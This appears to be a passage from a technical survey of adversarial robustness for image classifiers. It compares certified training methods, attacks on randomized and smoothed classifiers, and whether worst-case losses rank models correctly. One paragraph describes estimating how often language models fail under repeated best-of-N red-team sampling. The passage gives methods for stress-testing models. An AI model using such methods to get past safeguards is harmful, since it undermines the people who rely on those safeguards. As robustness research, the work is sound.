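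The whole TAPS method helped far more on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, raising certified accuracy from 56.14% with IBP to 61.56%, and ordinary accuracy from 67.27% to 75.09%. Mao and colleagues didn't test the single-attack version there, so it is unknown how much of the 5.42-point gain in certified accuracy comes from separate attacks.

### Accuracy and training cost in the original study

The main results use a seven-layer convolutional network. Each cell shows ordinary accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent. The figures for IBP and SABR come from the earlier papers on those methods.

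| Method | MNIST, 0.1 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 98.84 / 97.95 | 66.84 / 52.85 | 48.94 / 34.97 | 25.92 / 17.87 |
| SABR | 99.23 / 98.22 | 79.24 / 62.84 | 52.38 / 35.13 | 28.85 / 20.46 |
| TAPS | 99.19 / 98.39 | 75.09 / 61.56 | 49.76 / 35.10 | 28.34 / 20.82 |
| STAPS | 99.15 / 98.37 | 79.76 / 62.98 | 52.82 / 34.65 | 28.98 / 22.16 |

STAPS had the highest certified accuracy of the four methods on TinyImageNet and on CIFAR-10 at the smaller perturbation limit. At 8/255, all four were within half a percentage point of each other.

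The table's comparison with IBP overstates the gain from TAPS. It shows a gain of 8.71 points in certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but the gain was 5.42 points when Mao and colleagues trained and verified an IBP network themselves. The rest comes from differences in training and a stronger verifier.

They also repeated the best configuration three times on four of the benchmarks. In every case, the figure in their main results was above the average of the repeats. For TAPS on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, certified accuracy averaged 34.57%, with a standard deviation of 0.46 (0.61 for ordinary accuracy). That average is below IBP's published result, so TAPS's small lead over IBP in the table could easily be due to chance. For STAPS at 2/255, the average was 62.72%, slightly below SABR's published 62.84%.

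Training with TAPS took 3.4 hours on one graphics card for MNIST at ε = 0.3, 39 hours for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 85 hours for TinyImageNet. With 200 classes, every TinyImageNet image needs 199 attacks, although each runs through only the last layers of the network. Extending the back part from one ReLU layer to two tripled the TinyImageNet training time to 262 hours and raised certified accuracy by 0.02 points. STAPS took 239 hours for the result in the table. Mao and colleagues say that TAPS takes about as much computation as other recent methods and notably more than IBP, but they give no training times for the others.

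### Later losses with a single attacked input

De Palma and colleagues obtained better results with simpler losses, which they call expressive. An expressive loss has a parameter α between 0 and 1, and it increases continuously with α from the loss at one attacked input (α = 0) to the IBP loss (α = 1). SABR's loss is expressive if α is the size of its small box relative to the perturbation set.

They propose three ways of mixing the two ends. In the example, the attacked input u = v = 1 has a loss of 0.680 and the IBP loss is 2.104, so α = 0.5 gives the following values:

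| Loss | What it mixes | Value at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Exp-IBP | the logarithms of the two losses | 1.196 |
| CC-IBP | the logit differences, before computing cross-entropy | 1.294 |
| MTL-IBP | the two losses | 1.392 |

None of these losses uses a separate attack for each wrong class. The attack usually takes a single step on cross-entropy, while the IBP part provides a bound, and therefore a gradient, for each class. On TinyImageNet, CC-IBP reached 38.61% standard accuracy and 26.39% certified accuracy, compared with 28.98% and 22.16% for STAPS. On CIFAR-10, the gains over STAPS were below one percentage point in most cases.

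Much of the TinyImageNet improvement seems to come from tuning. When De Palma and colleagues tuned SABR themselves, it performed about as well as their new losses and far better than its published results. They take this as evidence that being able to adjust the balance between attack and IBP matters more than the formula used to combine them.

They also tested the premise behind TAPS, that a closer estimate of the worst-case loss gives a better network. They couldn't compute exact losses, so they used bounds from running branch and bound for 15 seconds on each logit difference of 100 CIFAR-10 images. For CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR, the settings with the best combination of ordinary and worst-case loss weren't necessarily those with the most accurate training loss. With the better settings, the training loss overestimated the branch-and-bound loss at 2/255 and underestimated it at 8/255. The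 test didn't include TAPS, but the result makes its thirty-fold smaller error a less convincing explanation for its accuracy.

### Certified training against ordinary attacks

Combining attacks with boxes can also make a network harder to attack, even when no proof is needed. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) studies this for adversarial training with one-step attacks. Such training takes little compute but can fail suddenly, when the network still withstands the one-step attack but its accuracy under PGD falls to almost zero. On CIFAR-10, this happened about halfway through 30 passes over the data at a perturbation radius of 8/255, and by the third pass at 24/255.

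Adding MTL-IBP, Exp-IBP or ForwAbs prevented the failure. ForwAbs penalizes the width of the IBP box, which it computes by multiplying the input widths by the absolute values of each layer's weights in turn, ignoring the ReLUs. This takes one pass through the network, compared with about two for IBP. At 24/255, some networks trained with a noisy one-step attack and one of these additions were more robust than networks trained with five-step PGD, and took less time to train. With shallower networks and longer training, training with IBP alone beat training with ten-step PGD at large perturbation limits on CIFAR-10.

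These results fit the finding that TAPS works almost as well with a single attack step. A weak attack seems to be enough if training also keeps the boxes small. The right balance depends on the purpose, though, since networks tuned for certified accuracy usually lose some robustness to attacks. Melis and colleagues report that a PGD-trained network kept 41.99% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 36.69% for their certified network of the same design. But the verifier couldn't prove the PGD-trained network robust on any of the first ten images, even with 1,000 seconds per image.

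### TAPS after retuning

Published comparisons of certified training methods often compare a carefully tuned new method with an older one at its original settings. *CTBENCH* (2024), a library and benchmark for certified training, retuned the main methods in a common set-up. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, certified accuracy rose from 98.39% to 98.52% for TAPS and from 97.95% to 98.26% for IBP, which cut TAPS's lead from 0.44 percentage points to 0.26.

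In August 2026, Kaulen and colleagues argued that a single pair of accuracies can't rank two methods, since most methods can trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy. For each method, they tried 300 settings and kept those that no other setting beat on both measures. The older methods' results improved considerably. CROWN-IBP, which computes some of its bounds more tightly than IBP, reached 30.82% ordinary and 22.20% certified accuracy on TinyImageNet, slightly better on both measures than the original STAPS result.

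Like most of the field, they chose settings by their results on the test images. Choosing them on separate validation images instead almost always gave worse results on CIFAR-10, so published figures are generally somewhat too high.

Another new method, Melis and colleagues' AD-CERT, combines the IBP loss with distillation. The network is trained to give one attacked version of an image probabilities similar to those that a PGD-trained teacher network gives the original. This sets a finite target for the gap between two logits, whereas cross-entropy on the attacked image keeps decreasing as the true class's logit rises further above the others.

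The table gives ordinary and certified accuracy as percentages. Where Kaulen and colleagues list two settings for a method, the table shows the one with the higher certified accuracy.

| Method | Source | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAPS or STAPS, whichever certifies more | *CTBENCH* figures in Melis and colleagues | 77.05 / 64.21 | 49.96 / 35.25 | 30.63 / 22.31 |
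| IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| SABR | Kaulen and colleagues | 80.15 / 64.44 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| MTL-IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / 30.67 |
| AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |

On these figures, MTL-IBP beats TAPS and STAPS on both measures in every column. The gap in certified accuracy is 0.02 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.36 points on TinyImageNet. IBP alone also does slightly better than TAPS and STAPS on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Melis and colleagues describe AD-CERT as the state of the art for ReLU networks on all these benchmarks, but the retuned SABR now beats it on both measures on TinyImageNet. TAPS remains close to the top on MNIST. At ε = 0.1, AD-CERT certifies 98.53% of the images, 0.01 points more than TAPS.

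Kaulen and colleagues didn't include TAPS in their search, so better settings for it may exist. Training TAPS with 300 settings on TinyImageNet to find them would take almost three years on one graphics card, at the original 85 hours per run.

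## What changes when the model's output is random?

The attacks described so far are designed for classifiers that always give the same output for the same input. Some classifiers add random noise to the picture, to their weights or to values inside the network, so one picture can get different labels on different runs. An attack on such a classifier usually averages over several draws of the noise at each step. These draws all use the same input, whereas multi-estimator PGD has a separate attacked point for each wrong class.

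### Average prediction or majority vote

A random classifier may mislabel an input on one run and label it correctly on the next, so the attacker needs an input for which the classifier's overall prediction is wrong. In *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, Däubener and Fischer (2022) average the outputs over the noise and pick the class with the highest average. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) study randomised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to every pixel and picks the label that the network gives most often.

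The two definitions can disagree. Suppose there are two classes, and the true class gets probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4 in three equally likely draws. Its average probability is 0.567, so the average prediction is correct, but the majority vote is wrong because two of the three draws favor the other class.

People use randomised smoothing because it comes with a certificate. If the most common label has probability p_A under the noise, the runner-up has p_B, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the vote can't change within a Euclidean distance of

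R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.64. Nobody can compute p_A and p_B exactly for a deep network, so the certificate relies on sampling and holds only with high probability.

A single vote is flat, like the 0–1 error, so it has no useful gradient. Salman and colleagues therefore minimize the average probability of the true class, and they report that this also finds good adversarial examples for the majority vote.

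### Averaging before the logarithm

At each step of PGD, Salman and colleagues estimate the gradient as follows:

1. Draw m noise patterns and add each one to the current picture.
2. Compute the true class's probability for each noisy copy.
3. Average the m probabilities.
4. Take minus the logarithm of the average, and differentiate it with respect to the pixels.

This is called a plug-in estimator because the average over m draws replaces the exact average, which nobody can compute. Swapping the third and fourth steps would give the average of the separate cross-entropies. The two objectives look similar but can prefer different inputs, as in this example with two classes and two equally likely draws:

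| | True class's probability in each draw | Average probability | Minus the log of the average | Average of minus the logs | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input P | 0.90, 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.673 | 1.113 | correct |
| Input Q | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.799 | 0.799 | error |

The negative logarithm is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the average of the negative logs is never below the negative log of the average. The two are equal when all the draws agree, as at Q. At P, one very bad draw raises the average of the negative logs so much that an exact attack would return P, although the classifier is still correct there.

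With two classes, ordinary cross-entropy always scores an error above a correct point. When the model's output is random, this is guaranteed only if we average before taking the log. With three or more classes, even averaging first leaves the familiar band of losses between ln 2 and ln K, where the highest value can belong to a correct prediction.

The order of averaging and taking the log also changes the gradient. At P, the second draw already favours the wrong class. Averaging the logs gives its logit difference 8.8 times as much weight as the first draw's, so the gradient mostly reflects a draw that is already misclassified. With the log of the average, the ratio is 1.2. Salman and colleagues report that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, who had suggested averaging the logs, found such attacks ineffective.

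If the objective is linear in the averaged outputs, averaging before or after taking the gradient gives the same result. Däubener and Fischer note that if a classifier averages its logits, the gradient of the average logit difference for one fixed wrong class is the average of the separate gradients.

### How many draws does an attack need?

With one draw (m = 1), the plug-in estimate takes the logarithm without averaging first, so its expected value is the average of the logs. This makes the estimate biased, but the bias approaches zero as m grows. At P, the expected estimate is 1.113 with one draw, 0.893 with two and 0.768 with four, compared with the correct value of 0.673.

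Salman and colleagues tested their attack on smoothed CIFAR-10 networks, using 20 steps and between 1 and 128 noise draws per step. With one draw, it was weaker than ordinary PGD run on the underlying network without noise. It became stronger as the number of draws increased, but they saw no noticeable improvement beyond 128. With 128 draws, the attack needs 20 × 128 = 2,560 gradient computations per image, so comparing objectives fairly requires counting draws as well as steps, restarts and target classes.

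Training with such an attack would take too long, so they trained with at most eight draws. Even so, their best networks had a certified accuracy of 58% on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 0.5, compared with 43% for Cohen and colleagues' networks.

They also tried an estimator that doesn't need the network's gradients. A result known as Stein's lemma says that the gradient of the average probability equals the average of

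(noise pattern / σ²) × (true class's probability with that noise)

This estimate of the gradient is unbiased and works even if the network returns only labels, but in practice the attack was quite weak. Salman and colleagues speculate that the estimate varies too much from one set of draws to the next.

A rough calculation supports them. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values. Suppose the true class's average probability is 0.9 and the attack uses 128 draws. The random error in the gradient estimate is then at least about 25 times as long as the longest gradient the smoothed classifier could have at that point, according to a bound in their appendix. Reducing the error to that gradient's length would take about 80,000 draws.

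### Attack draws and prediction draws

An attacker computes the perturbation with one set of draws, and the classifier then makes its prediction with another. Däubener and Fischer analyse the mismatch between the two sets. For a classifier whose outputs are linear in the pixels, they show that an attack towards a given wrong class has to travel a distance of

(true class's lead) / (length of the lead's gradient × cos(angle))

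The lead and its gradient come from the prediction draws, and the angle is between the attack's direction and the direction in which the lead falls fastest. For example, if the lead is 1 and its gradient has length 2, an attack in the direction of fastest fall needs a distance of 0.5. An attack 60 degrees away from that direction needs a distance of 1, and one 90 degrees or more away never reaches that class.

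A classifier is therefore harder to attack if it has a larger lead, a smaller gradient or a larger angle. The angle tends to grow when the gradients vary more between draws. Using more draws in the attack reduces this variation and makes the attack's direction more accurate. In Däubener and Fischer's experiments on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, every model's accuracy under attack fell as the number of attack draws increased. An attack with many steps may need fewer draws per step, because each step uses new noise.

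Using more draws for the final prediction had much less effect. Increasing the number from 1 to 100 changed accuracy under attack by less than one percentage point on five of six networks. On the sixth, accuracy under attack rose by 3.3 points, but accuracy on unaltered pictures also rose by 6.6 points. According to the theory, robustness should stay nearly the same because more prediction draws reduce both the angle and the average length of the gradient, and the two effects cancel.

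Däubener and Fischer also say that even infinitely many attack draws can't reduce the angle to zero, because the prediction is still random. This is true when the prediction uses a limited number of draws. If the prediction averages over very many draws, the classifier is almost deterministic, and an attacker with enough draws can aim at it accurately.

The evidence on gradient variance is less clear. In each pair of networks with the same architecture, the one with more variable predictions was more robust. In one pair, the standard deviation of the gradient was 0.096 for the more robust network and 0.032 for the other, and their accuracies under attack were 47.96% and 36.50%, but the two networks also had different training objectives. For the two CIFAR-10 networks, the reported standard deviations both round to zero, so we can't tell from them whether gradient variance caused the 4.2-point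 difference in accuracy. The more robust network also had a smaller average gradient, which would help it even without any randomness.

### Is cross-entropy better against random models?

AutoAttack normally combines cross-entropy with targeted DLR. For randomised defences, Croce and Hein use untargeted DLR instead. They keep cross-entropy because maximising it lowers the classifier's confidence in the true class, which helps when a single misclassification isn't enough. An input that barely crosses the decision boundary may be classified correctly on the next random draw, but one with a very low probability for the true class will probably stay misclassified.

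This argument explains well why FAB, which searches for the smallest successful change, does badly on these defences. On one model, accuracy was 62.71% under FAB and 9.15% under cross-entropy. The argument is less convincing against the margin loss or DLR, which can also keep rising after the label has changed, as long as the attack doesn't stop at the first error.

Cross-entropy beat DLR in all nine of Croce and Hein's comparisons, by 0.56 to 5.44 points. Six of these involve three versions of one model, tested at two perturbation limits. Noise had so little influence on that model that Croce and Hein attacked one version without averaging over random draws and reused the adversarial examples on the other two. The other three comparisons are better evidence about randomness. In those, they averaged 20 gradients at every step, and the differences were 0.56, 1.8 and 2.8 points.

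Averaging 20 cross-entropy gradients amounts to taking the log for each random draw and then averaging, which Salman and colleagues warn against. This still lowered accuracy well below the published figures for all three defences. Whether the log or the average comes first probably matters less when the draws mostly agree, since the two objectives are then almost equal.

Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing*, found the opposite ranking for a classifier that can refuse to answer. Their network adds noise to its internal features, takes a majority vote over 100 draws and rejects the picture if the winning class has too few votes. With rejection, attacks based on the margin loss estimated robustness significantly better than AutoAttack. Addepalli and colleagues suggest that this is because rejection implicitly depends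 on the margin. To succeed, the attacker needs one wrong class to win most of the votes, but an attack on cross-entropy can spread probability over several wrong classes.

Averaging gradients over draws didn't strengthen the attack on their network. The noise also changed the results very little. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 51.00% with the vote and 50.64% without noise. A single draw may therefore be enough when the noise has little effect, but an evaluator has to try more draws to find out.

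### Fresh draws for the final test

An attack can exploit the particular noise drawn while it runs, so the final test needs new draws. So does choosing between several attacked versions of a picture. Suppose four attacks each produce a picture that fools the classifier on half of all draws. If we test each picture once and keep any that succeeds, at least one will succeed 94% of the time, but the one we keep will still fool the classifier on only half of new draws. Croce and Hein classify every attacked picture five times and report the average. For the combined attack, they select the version of each picture that the classifier gets wrong most often, then measure accuracy on the selected pictures.

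The final prediction also needs enough draws for a stable vote. Suppose there are two classes and the network gives the correct label on 60% of draws. A single draw is wrong 40% of the time, a majority of five draws is wrong 32% of the time, and a majority of 101 is wrong about 2% of the time. With too few draws, the test can therefore count errors that the ideal majority vote wouldn't make.

Salman and colleagues use 100,000 draws for each prediction. Their procedure abstains unless a statistical test with a 0.1% error rate confirms which label is most common. A 60–40 split in 100 draws would fail this test, but a 600–400 split in 1,000 would pass. An abstention doesn't count as a correct answer, so measured accuracy under attack rises with the number of prediction draws.

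Counting a picture as broken if any one of many tries fails is a much harsher test. If each try fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in N tries is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If the classifier gets an unaltered picture wrong on 1% of draws, the chance of at least one wrong draw is 63% after 100 tries and more than 99.99% after 1,000. When a single wrong draw counts as a break, almost any picture with a non-zero failure rate will eventually count as broken, even if nobody attacks it. Evaluators who use this rule should also apply it to the unaltered pictures, with the same number of tries. The rule makes sense when a deployed system answers with a single draw, people can ask repeatedly, and one failure is enough to cause harm.

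Language models are often used this way, and collecting thousands of responses to every prompt is rarely practical for testers. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use a smaller number of responses to estimate the share of prompts with at least one failure in N responses. Putting each prompt's observed failure rate into the formula above underestimates this share. A prompt with a true failure rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of showing no failures in 100 responses. The formula then gives it no chance of ever failing, although its chance of failing at least once in 1,000 responses is over 99%. Feng and colleagues instead assume that failure rates across prompts follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit it to the number of failures for each prompt. With 100 responses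 to each of 159 prompts, their predictions for 1,000 responses were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 when using the observed rates directly. The fitted distribution applies only to the prompts and testing procedure used to produce it, so a different set of prompts needs a new fit.

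## Does a lower worst-case loss mean a more robust model?

A model can have a lower average worst-case loss than another and still be less robust, even if we know the exact highest cross-entropy in every test image's perturbation set. The average depends on how confident the model is on each image, while robust accuracy depends only on whether some perturbation in the set makes the model misclassify the image.

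### Which losses always rank models correctly?

Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) prove two theorems about this in the 2026 revision of *Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks*. The theorems also cover attackers who may move some pictures further than others within an average budget, but the ordinary case, where each picture moves by at most ε, is enough here.

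The first theorem concerns losses that rank every pair of models by robust accuracy, on every data set and at every ε. Only one kind of loss does this:

loss = b_y + a × (0–1 error), with a > 0

The constant b_y can depend on the true label y without affecting the ranking, because altering a picture doesn't change its true label and both models' totals contain the same constants.

The proof rules out every other loss in four steps:

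1. Every error must have a higher loss than every correct output. Otherwise the loss would misrank two models on a test set of one picture.
2. All correct outputs for a label must have the same loss. Suppose errors have a loss of 1, while correct outputs can have 0.1 or 0.6. A model that errs on 10% of pictures and has a loss of 0.1 on the rest averages 0.19. A model that is always right with a loss of 0.6 looks worse.
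3. All errors for a label must have the same loss. Suppose correct outputs have a loss of 0, while errors can have 1 or 5. A model that errs on 60% of pictures at 1 averages 0.6, and a model that errs on 40% at 5 averages 2.
4. The gap between errors and correct outputs must be the same for every label, by a similar argument with two labels.

To extend this to attacks, Le and colleagues place the pictures far enough apart that their perturbation sets don't overlap, and use models whose output is constant around each picture. The attacker can't change the output, so the worst-case loss equals the ordinary loss. The first theorem therefore describes a familiar fact about ordinary testing, that the model with the lower test loss isn't always the more accurate one.

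The margin loss fails at the second step, when it is averaged over pictures. An attack on one model needs only the sign of the loss, which shows whether the model misclassifies a given input, but the average also depends on how far each value is from zero.

### A fragile model with the lower loss

The second theorem shows how wrong the ranking can be. It applies to any loss that meets two conditions: some correct output has a lower loss than every error, and the range of losses for errors starts at or below the point where the range for correct outputs ends. Cross-entropy meets both conditions because the losses of errors start at ln 2 and those of correct outputs go up to ln K. For the margin loss and DLR, the two ranges meet at zero.

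For every such loss and every ε, there are a data set and two models where the first model is perfectly robust and the second has a robust accuracy as close to zero as we like, yet the second has the lower worst-case loss.

A small example has three classes, ten pictures and two models, one steady and one fragile. The steady model gives the logit differences (−0.1, −2) for every version of every picture. The fragile model gives (−10, −10) on all ten unaltered pictures. On nine of them, altering the picture can move the model's output along a straight line to (0.01, −10), which is barely an error. On the tenth, the output never changes.

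| | Steady model | Fragile model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered pictures | 100% | 100% |
| Robust accuracy | 100% | 10% |
| Average worst-case cross-entropy | 0.713 | 0.628 |
| Average worst-case margin loss | −0.1 | −0.991 |
| Average worst-case DLR | −0.05 | −0.099 |

The fragile model scores better on all three worst-case losses, and a better attack wouldn't change this, because these are exact maxima. On each of the nine fragile pictures, all three losses are highest at a misclassified input.

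With cross-entropy, the fragile model looks better even without its tenth picture, because its loss on the other nine is only 0.698. The margin loss and DLR give every error a higher value than every correct output, so under them the fragile model can look better only if it is right by a wide margin on some pictures.

Rescaling the logits can change which model has the lower loss. If we multiply the steady model's logits by 100, its predictions and robustness stay the same, but its cross-entropy falls to 0.00005 and its margin loss to −10, both lower than the fragile model's. DLR doesn't depend on scale, so it is still lower for the fragile model.

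### What a low loss still guarantees

Every error has a cross-entropy of at least ln 2, so the average worst-case cross-entropy limits the share of pictures that an attack can break:

robust error ≤ (average worst-case cross-entropy) / ln 2

For the fragile model, this gives an upper bound of 90.7%, and the true figure is 90%. A model with almost no robustness can therefore have a lower loss than a robust one only when both losses are fairly high.

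The guarantee holds only for the true worst-case loss or an upper bound on it, not for the loss an attack finds. Even a very low average margin loss gives no such guarantee, because one image that the model classifies correctly with high confidence can offset any number of narrow errors.

The second theorem shows only that reversals are possible. Le and colleagues choose the data and the models freely, and the model with almost no robustness in their proof is wrong at one isolated point. The line of outputs in the example above shows that a continuous model can have the same problem, but we can't infer from either construction how often trained networks have it.

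### Reversed pairs of trained networks

Le and colleagues looked for reversals among published CIFAR-10 networks by comparing a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, with eight others. They computed each network's highest cross-entropy and its classification error over the same altered pictures. On the full test set, one of the eight was more accurate than the ResNet-18 but had a higher cross-entropy. This held with the ordinary limit ε and with both average budgets they tried.

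The cross-entropies in this comparison are probably well below the true worst cases. For each picture, Le and colleagues considered only the original and at most one altered version, the nearest error found by a search on logit differences. If that search found no error within ε, only the original remained under the ordinary limit. The result is therefore partly a comparison of ordinary test losses, and a proper cross-entropy attack on both networks could reverse their order.

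For each of the eight pairs, they also found an unaltered picture that one network misclassified with a lower cross-entropy than the other had when classifying it correctly. Both losses must lie between ln 2 and ln 10, or 0.693 and 2.303. The second network also classified every altered candidate correctly, so on a test set of just that picture, the first network has the lower loss but 0% accuracy, while the second has 100%. Le and colleagues selected these pictures for the purpose. The original had the highest cross-entropy of all the candidates, which is another sign that there were few candidates, since a small gradient step would normally raise the loss.

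Counting errors avoids the problem in the theorems, but the ranking of models then depends on how many errors the attack misses on each one. In Le and colleagues' results, the order of three networks of the same design, WRN-28-10, changes with the attack. The minimum-margin attack in the last column first selects the most likely target classes.

| Network trained by | Accuracy without attack (%) | APGD, cross-entropy (%) | APGD, DLR (%) | Minimum-margin attack (%) |
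|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu, Sun and others, 2023 | 93.69 | 67.08 | 68.89 | 65.84 |
| Cui, Tian and others, 2024 | 92.16 | 70.54 | 68.66 | 67.84 |
| Wang, Pang and others, 2023 | 92.44 | 70.21 | 68.25 | 67.46 |

DLR ranks the first network as the most robust of the three, but under the minimum-margin attack that network scores at least 1.6 points below each of the others. The last column is the most credible because it has the lowest figure for every network. Cross-entropy happens to rank the networks in the same order as the last column, even though it is a weaker attack than DLR on all but the first network.

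### Calibration and consistency

Theorists usually require a surrogate loss to be consistent, which is a weaker condition than ranking every pair of models correctly. A loss is consistent if training that minimizes the average loss also minimizes the error rate. Calibration is the same requirement applied to one input at a time. Robey and colleagues note that the two are equivalent in ordinary classification, as Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe showed in 2006.

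The equivalence can fail under attack because one altered picture may belong to several perturbation sets, so a model can't choose the best output for each input separately. Suppose, for example, that there are two classes and only one picture, whose true label is positive half the time and negative the other half. Let s be the logit of the positive class minus that of the negative class. No model can have an average worst-case cross-entropy below ln 2 = 0.6931 or a robust error below 50%.

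| Model | Average worst-case cross-entropy | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| s = 0.1 for every version of the picture | 0.6944 | 50% |
| s = 0.001 for some versions, −0.001 for others | 0.6936 | 100% |

The second model is always wrong because the attacker can choose a version with the wrong sign, whichever label is true. As we shrink the model's values of s towards zero, its loss approaches the lowest possible value, but its robust error stays at 100%. Cross-entropy is therefore not consistent under attack, even with two classes, where an exact cross-entropy attack finds every error. Without an attacker, both models would be wrong half of the time.

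Other convex losses have the same problem here, because s = 0 also minimises their average. A loss that levels off can avoid it. One example is 1 minus the score in favour of the true label, clipped to the range [0, 1]. With this loss, a model with s = 1 everywhere averages 0.5 and the second model in the table averages 1, so training favours predicting one label consistently.

According to Robey and colleagues, Bao and colleagues (2020) and Meunier and colleagues (2022) claimed that no convex loss is calibrated for linear models under attack, although some non-convex losses are. Robey and colleagues write that Awasthi and colleagues (2021) challenged this claim and extended the calibration results beyond linear models. The more important disagreement is about whether calibration is enough. Awasthi and colleagues corrected a claim in Bao and colleagues' paper by showing that a calibrated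 loss can still be inconsistent under attack.

Frank and Niles-Weed (2023) then worked out exactly which losses are consistent for every two-class data distribution when training may choose any classifier. Convex losses are not, but some losses that level off are. Frank (2026) showed that, under some assumptions about the distribution, convex losses are consistent exactly when the best robust classifier is, in a certain sense, unique. It is not unique in the example above, because always answering "positive" and always answering "negative" are equally good.

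These results are about training that gets very close to the lowest possible loss. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) shows how to calculate that lowest value for cross-entropy and other convex losses when there are more than two classes. For a finite set of images, the calculation becomes a convex optimisation problem. No network of any architecture can have a lower worst-case loss on those images, so a network's loss can fall at most by the difference between its current worst-case loss and this value.

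### Training with two different objectives

In Mądry and colleagues' min-max training, the attacker raises the cross-entropy and the defender lowers it. This is a zero-sum game, because one side's gain is the other's loss. Robey and colleagues propose a non-zero-sum version with different objectives for the two sides. The attacker uses BETA, which maximises each logit difference separately, and the defender changes the weights to lower the cross-entropy on the altered image that BETA returns.

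An alternative version trains on all the altered pictures, one for each wrong class, and gives more weight to those with larger logit differences. If two pictures have logit differences of 0.3 and −0.1, their weights are 0.6 and 0.4 at the mildest natural setting, μ = 1. The published results are for the simpler version.

Lowering a picture's worst-case cross-entropy below ln 2 guarantees that the model is robust on that picture, whichever perturbed input has the highest loss. Robey and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that ordinary adversarial training guarantees no improvement in robustness, because the attacker may return an input that is still classified correctly.

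The non-zero-sum version has a similar guarantee with a tighter bound, though both guarantees assume exact attacks. In the triangle of reachable outputs, cross-entropy peaks at a correctly classified corner. Ordinary training would lower the loss of 1.033 at that corner, while BETA would lower the loss of 0.910 at an actual error. The new training loss doesn't rank models reliably either. It equals the worst-case cross-entropy for both models above, 0.713 for the steady one and 0.628 for the fragile one.

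Robey and colleagues cite related work by Mianjy and Arora on two-class problems, where the attacker maximises a "reflected" cross-entropy. This loss and ordinary cross-entropy both rise with the wrong class's logit minus the correct class's, so maximising either one exactly gives the same input. Any benefit must come from the search for that input. When the model is confidently right, the reflected loss has a slope near 1, while the slope of ordinary cross-entropy is near zero.

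### How well does BETA training work?

Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and compared BETA training with PGD training and two of its variants, TRADES and MART. They tested two saved versions of each network: the one that did best on separate validation images and the last one. Each cell gives the accuracy in per cent of the best version, then the last.

| Training method and attack steps | No attack | APGD | BETA, 10 steps | PGD, 40 steps |
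|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 | 83.71 / 83.21 | 44.36 / 42.62 | 43.64 / 40.21 | 45.91 / 39.45 |
| TRADES, 10 | 81.64 / 81.42 | 43.34 / 41.33 | 44.31 / 40.97 | 47.76 / 42.92 |
| MART, 10 | 78.80 / 77.20 | 45.00 / 42.90 | 44.81 / 41.22 | 48.41 / 41.55 |
| BETA, 5 | 87.02 / 86.67 | 41.44 / 41.02 | 42.62 / 42.61 | 43.94 / 42.56 |
| BETA, 10 | 85.37 / 85.30 | 44.32 / 44.12 | 44.54 / 44.36 | 45.22 / 45.00 |
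| BETA, 20 | 82.11 / 81.72 | 45.27 / 45.25 | 46.91 / 45.90 | 49.20 / 48.70 |

Each attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the fairest figure for each network is the lowest in its row. For the best versions, this is 44.32% for BETA training with 10 steps, 43.64% for PGD, 43.34% for TRADES and 44.81% for MART. With 20 steps, BETA training reaches 45.27%, 0.46 points above MART. BETA training with 10 steps also gives ordinary accuracy 1.66 points higher than PGD training and 6.57 points higher than MART.

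Differences of half a point mean little in this table. On the last TRADES network, PGD left 42.92% accuracy with 40 steps and 42.31% with 10. The longer attack should be at least as strong, so at least 0.6 points of variation comes from the testing. APGD also left 1.35 points more accuracy than 40-step PGD on the last MART-trained network, and the gap was wider on the PGD-trained one.

The best version of a network trained with the one-step fast gradient sign method classified 81.96% of unaltered pictures correctly, but 94.26% of pictures altered by that same attack. Accuracy could never rise under an attack that kept the original picture whenever it couldn't find a worse one. By the end of training, APGD could make the network misclassify every picture. The network had learned to resist one specific attack, so its low loss under that attack was not evidence of robustness.

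### Does BETA training prevent robust overfitting?

BETA training has a clearer advantage in the last versions of the networks. Adversarially trained networks often show robust overfitting, where robust accuracy on test images peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then falls with further training. Under PGD with 40 steps, the networks trained with PGD, TRADES and MART lost between 4.8 and 6.9 points of robust accuracy from the best version to the last, while the BETA-trained networks lost between 0.2 and 1.4. Under APGD, the drop was about 2 points for the networks trained with PGD, TRADES and MART, and at most 0.4 for the BETA-trained networks.

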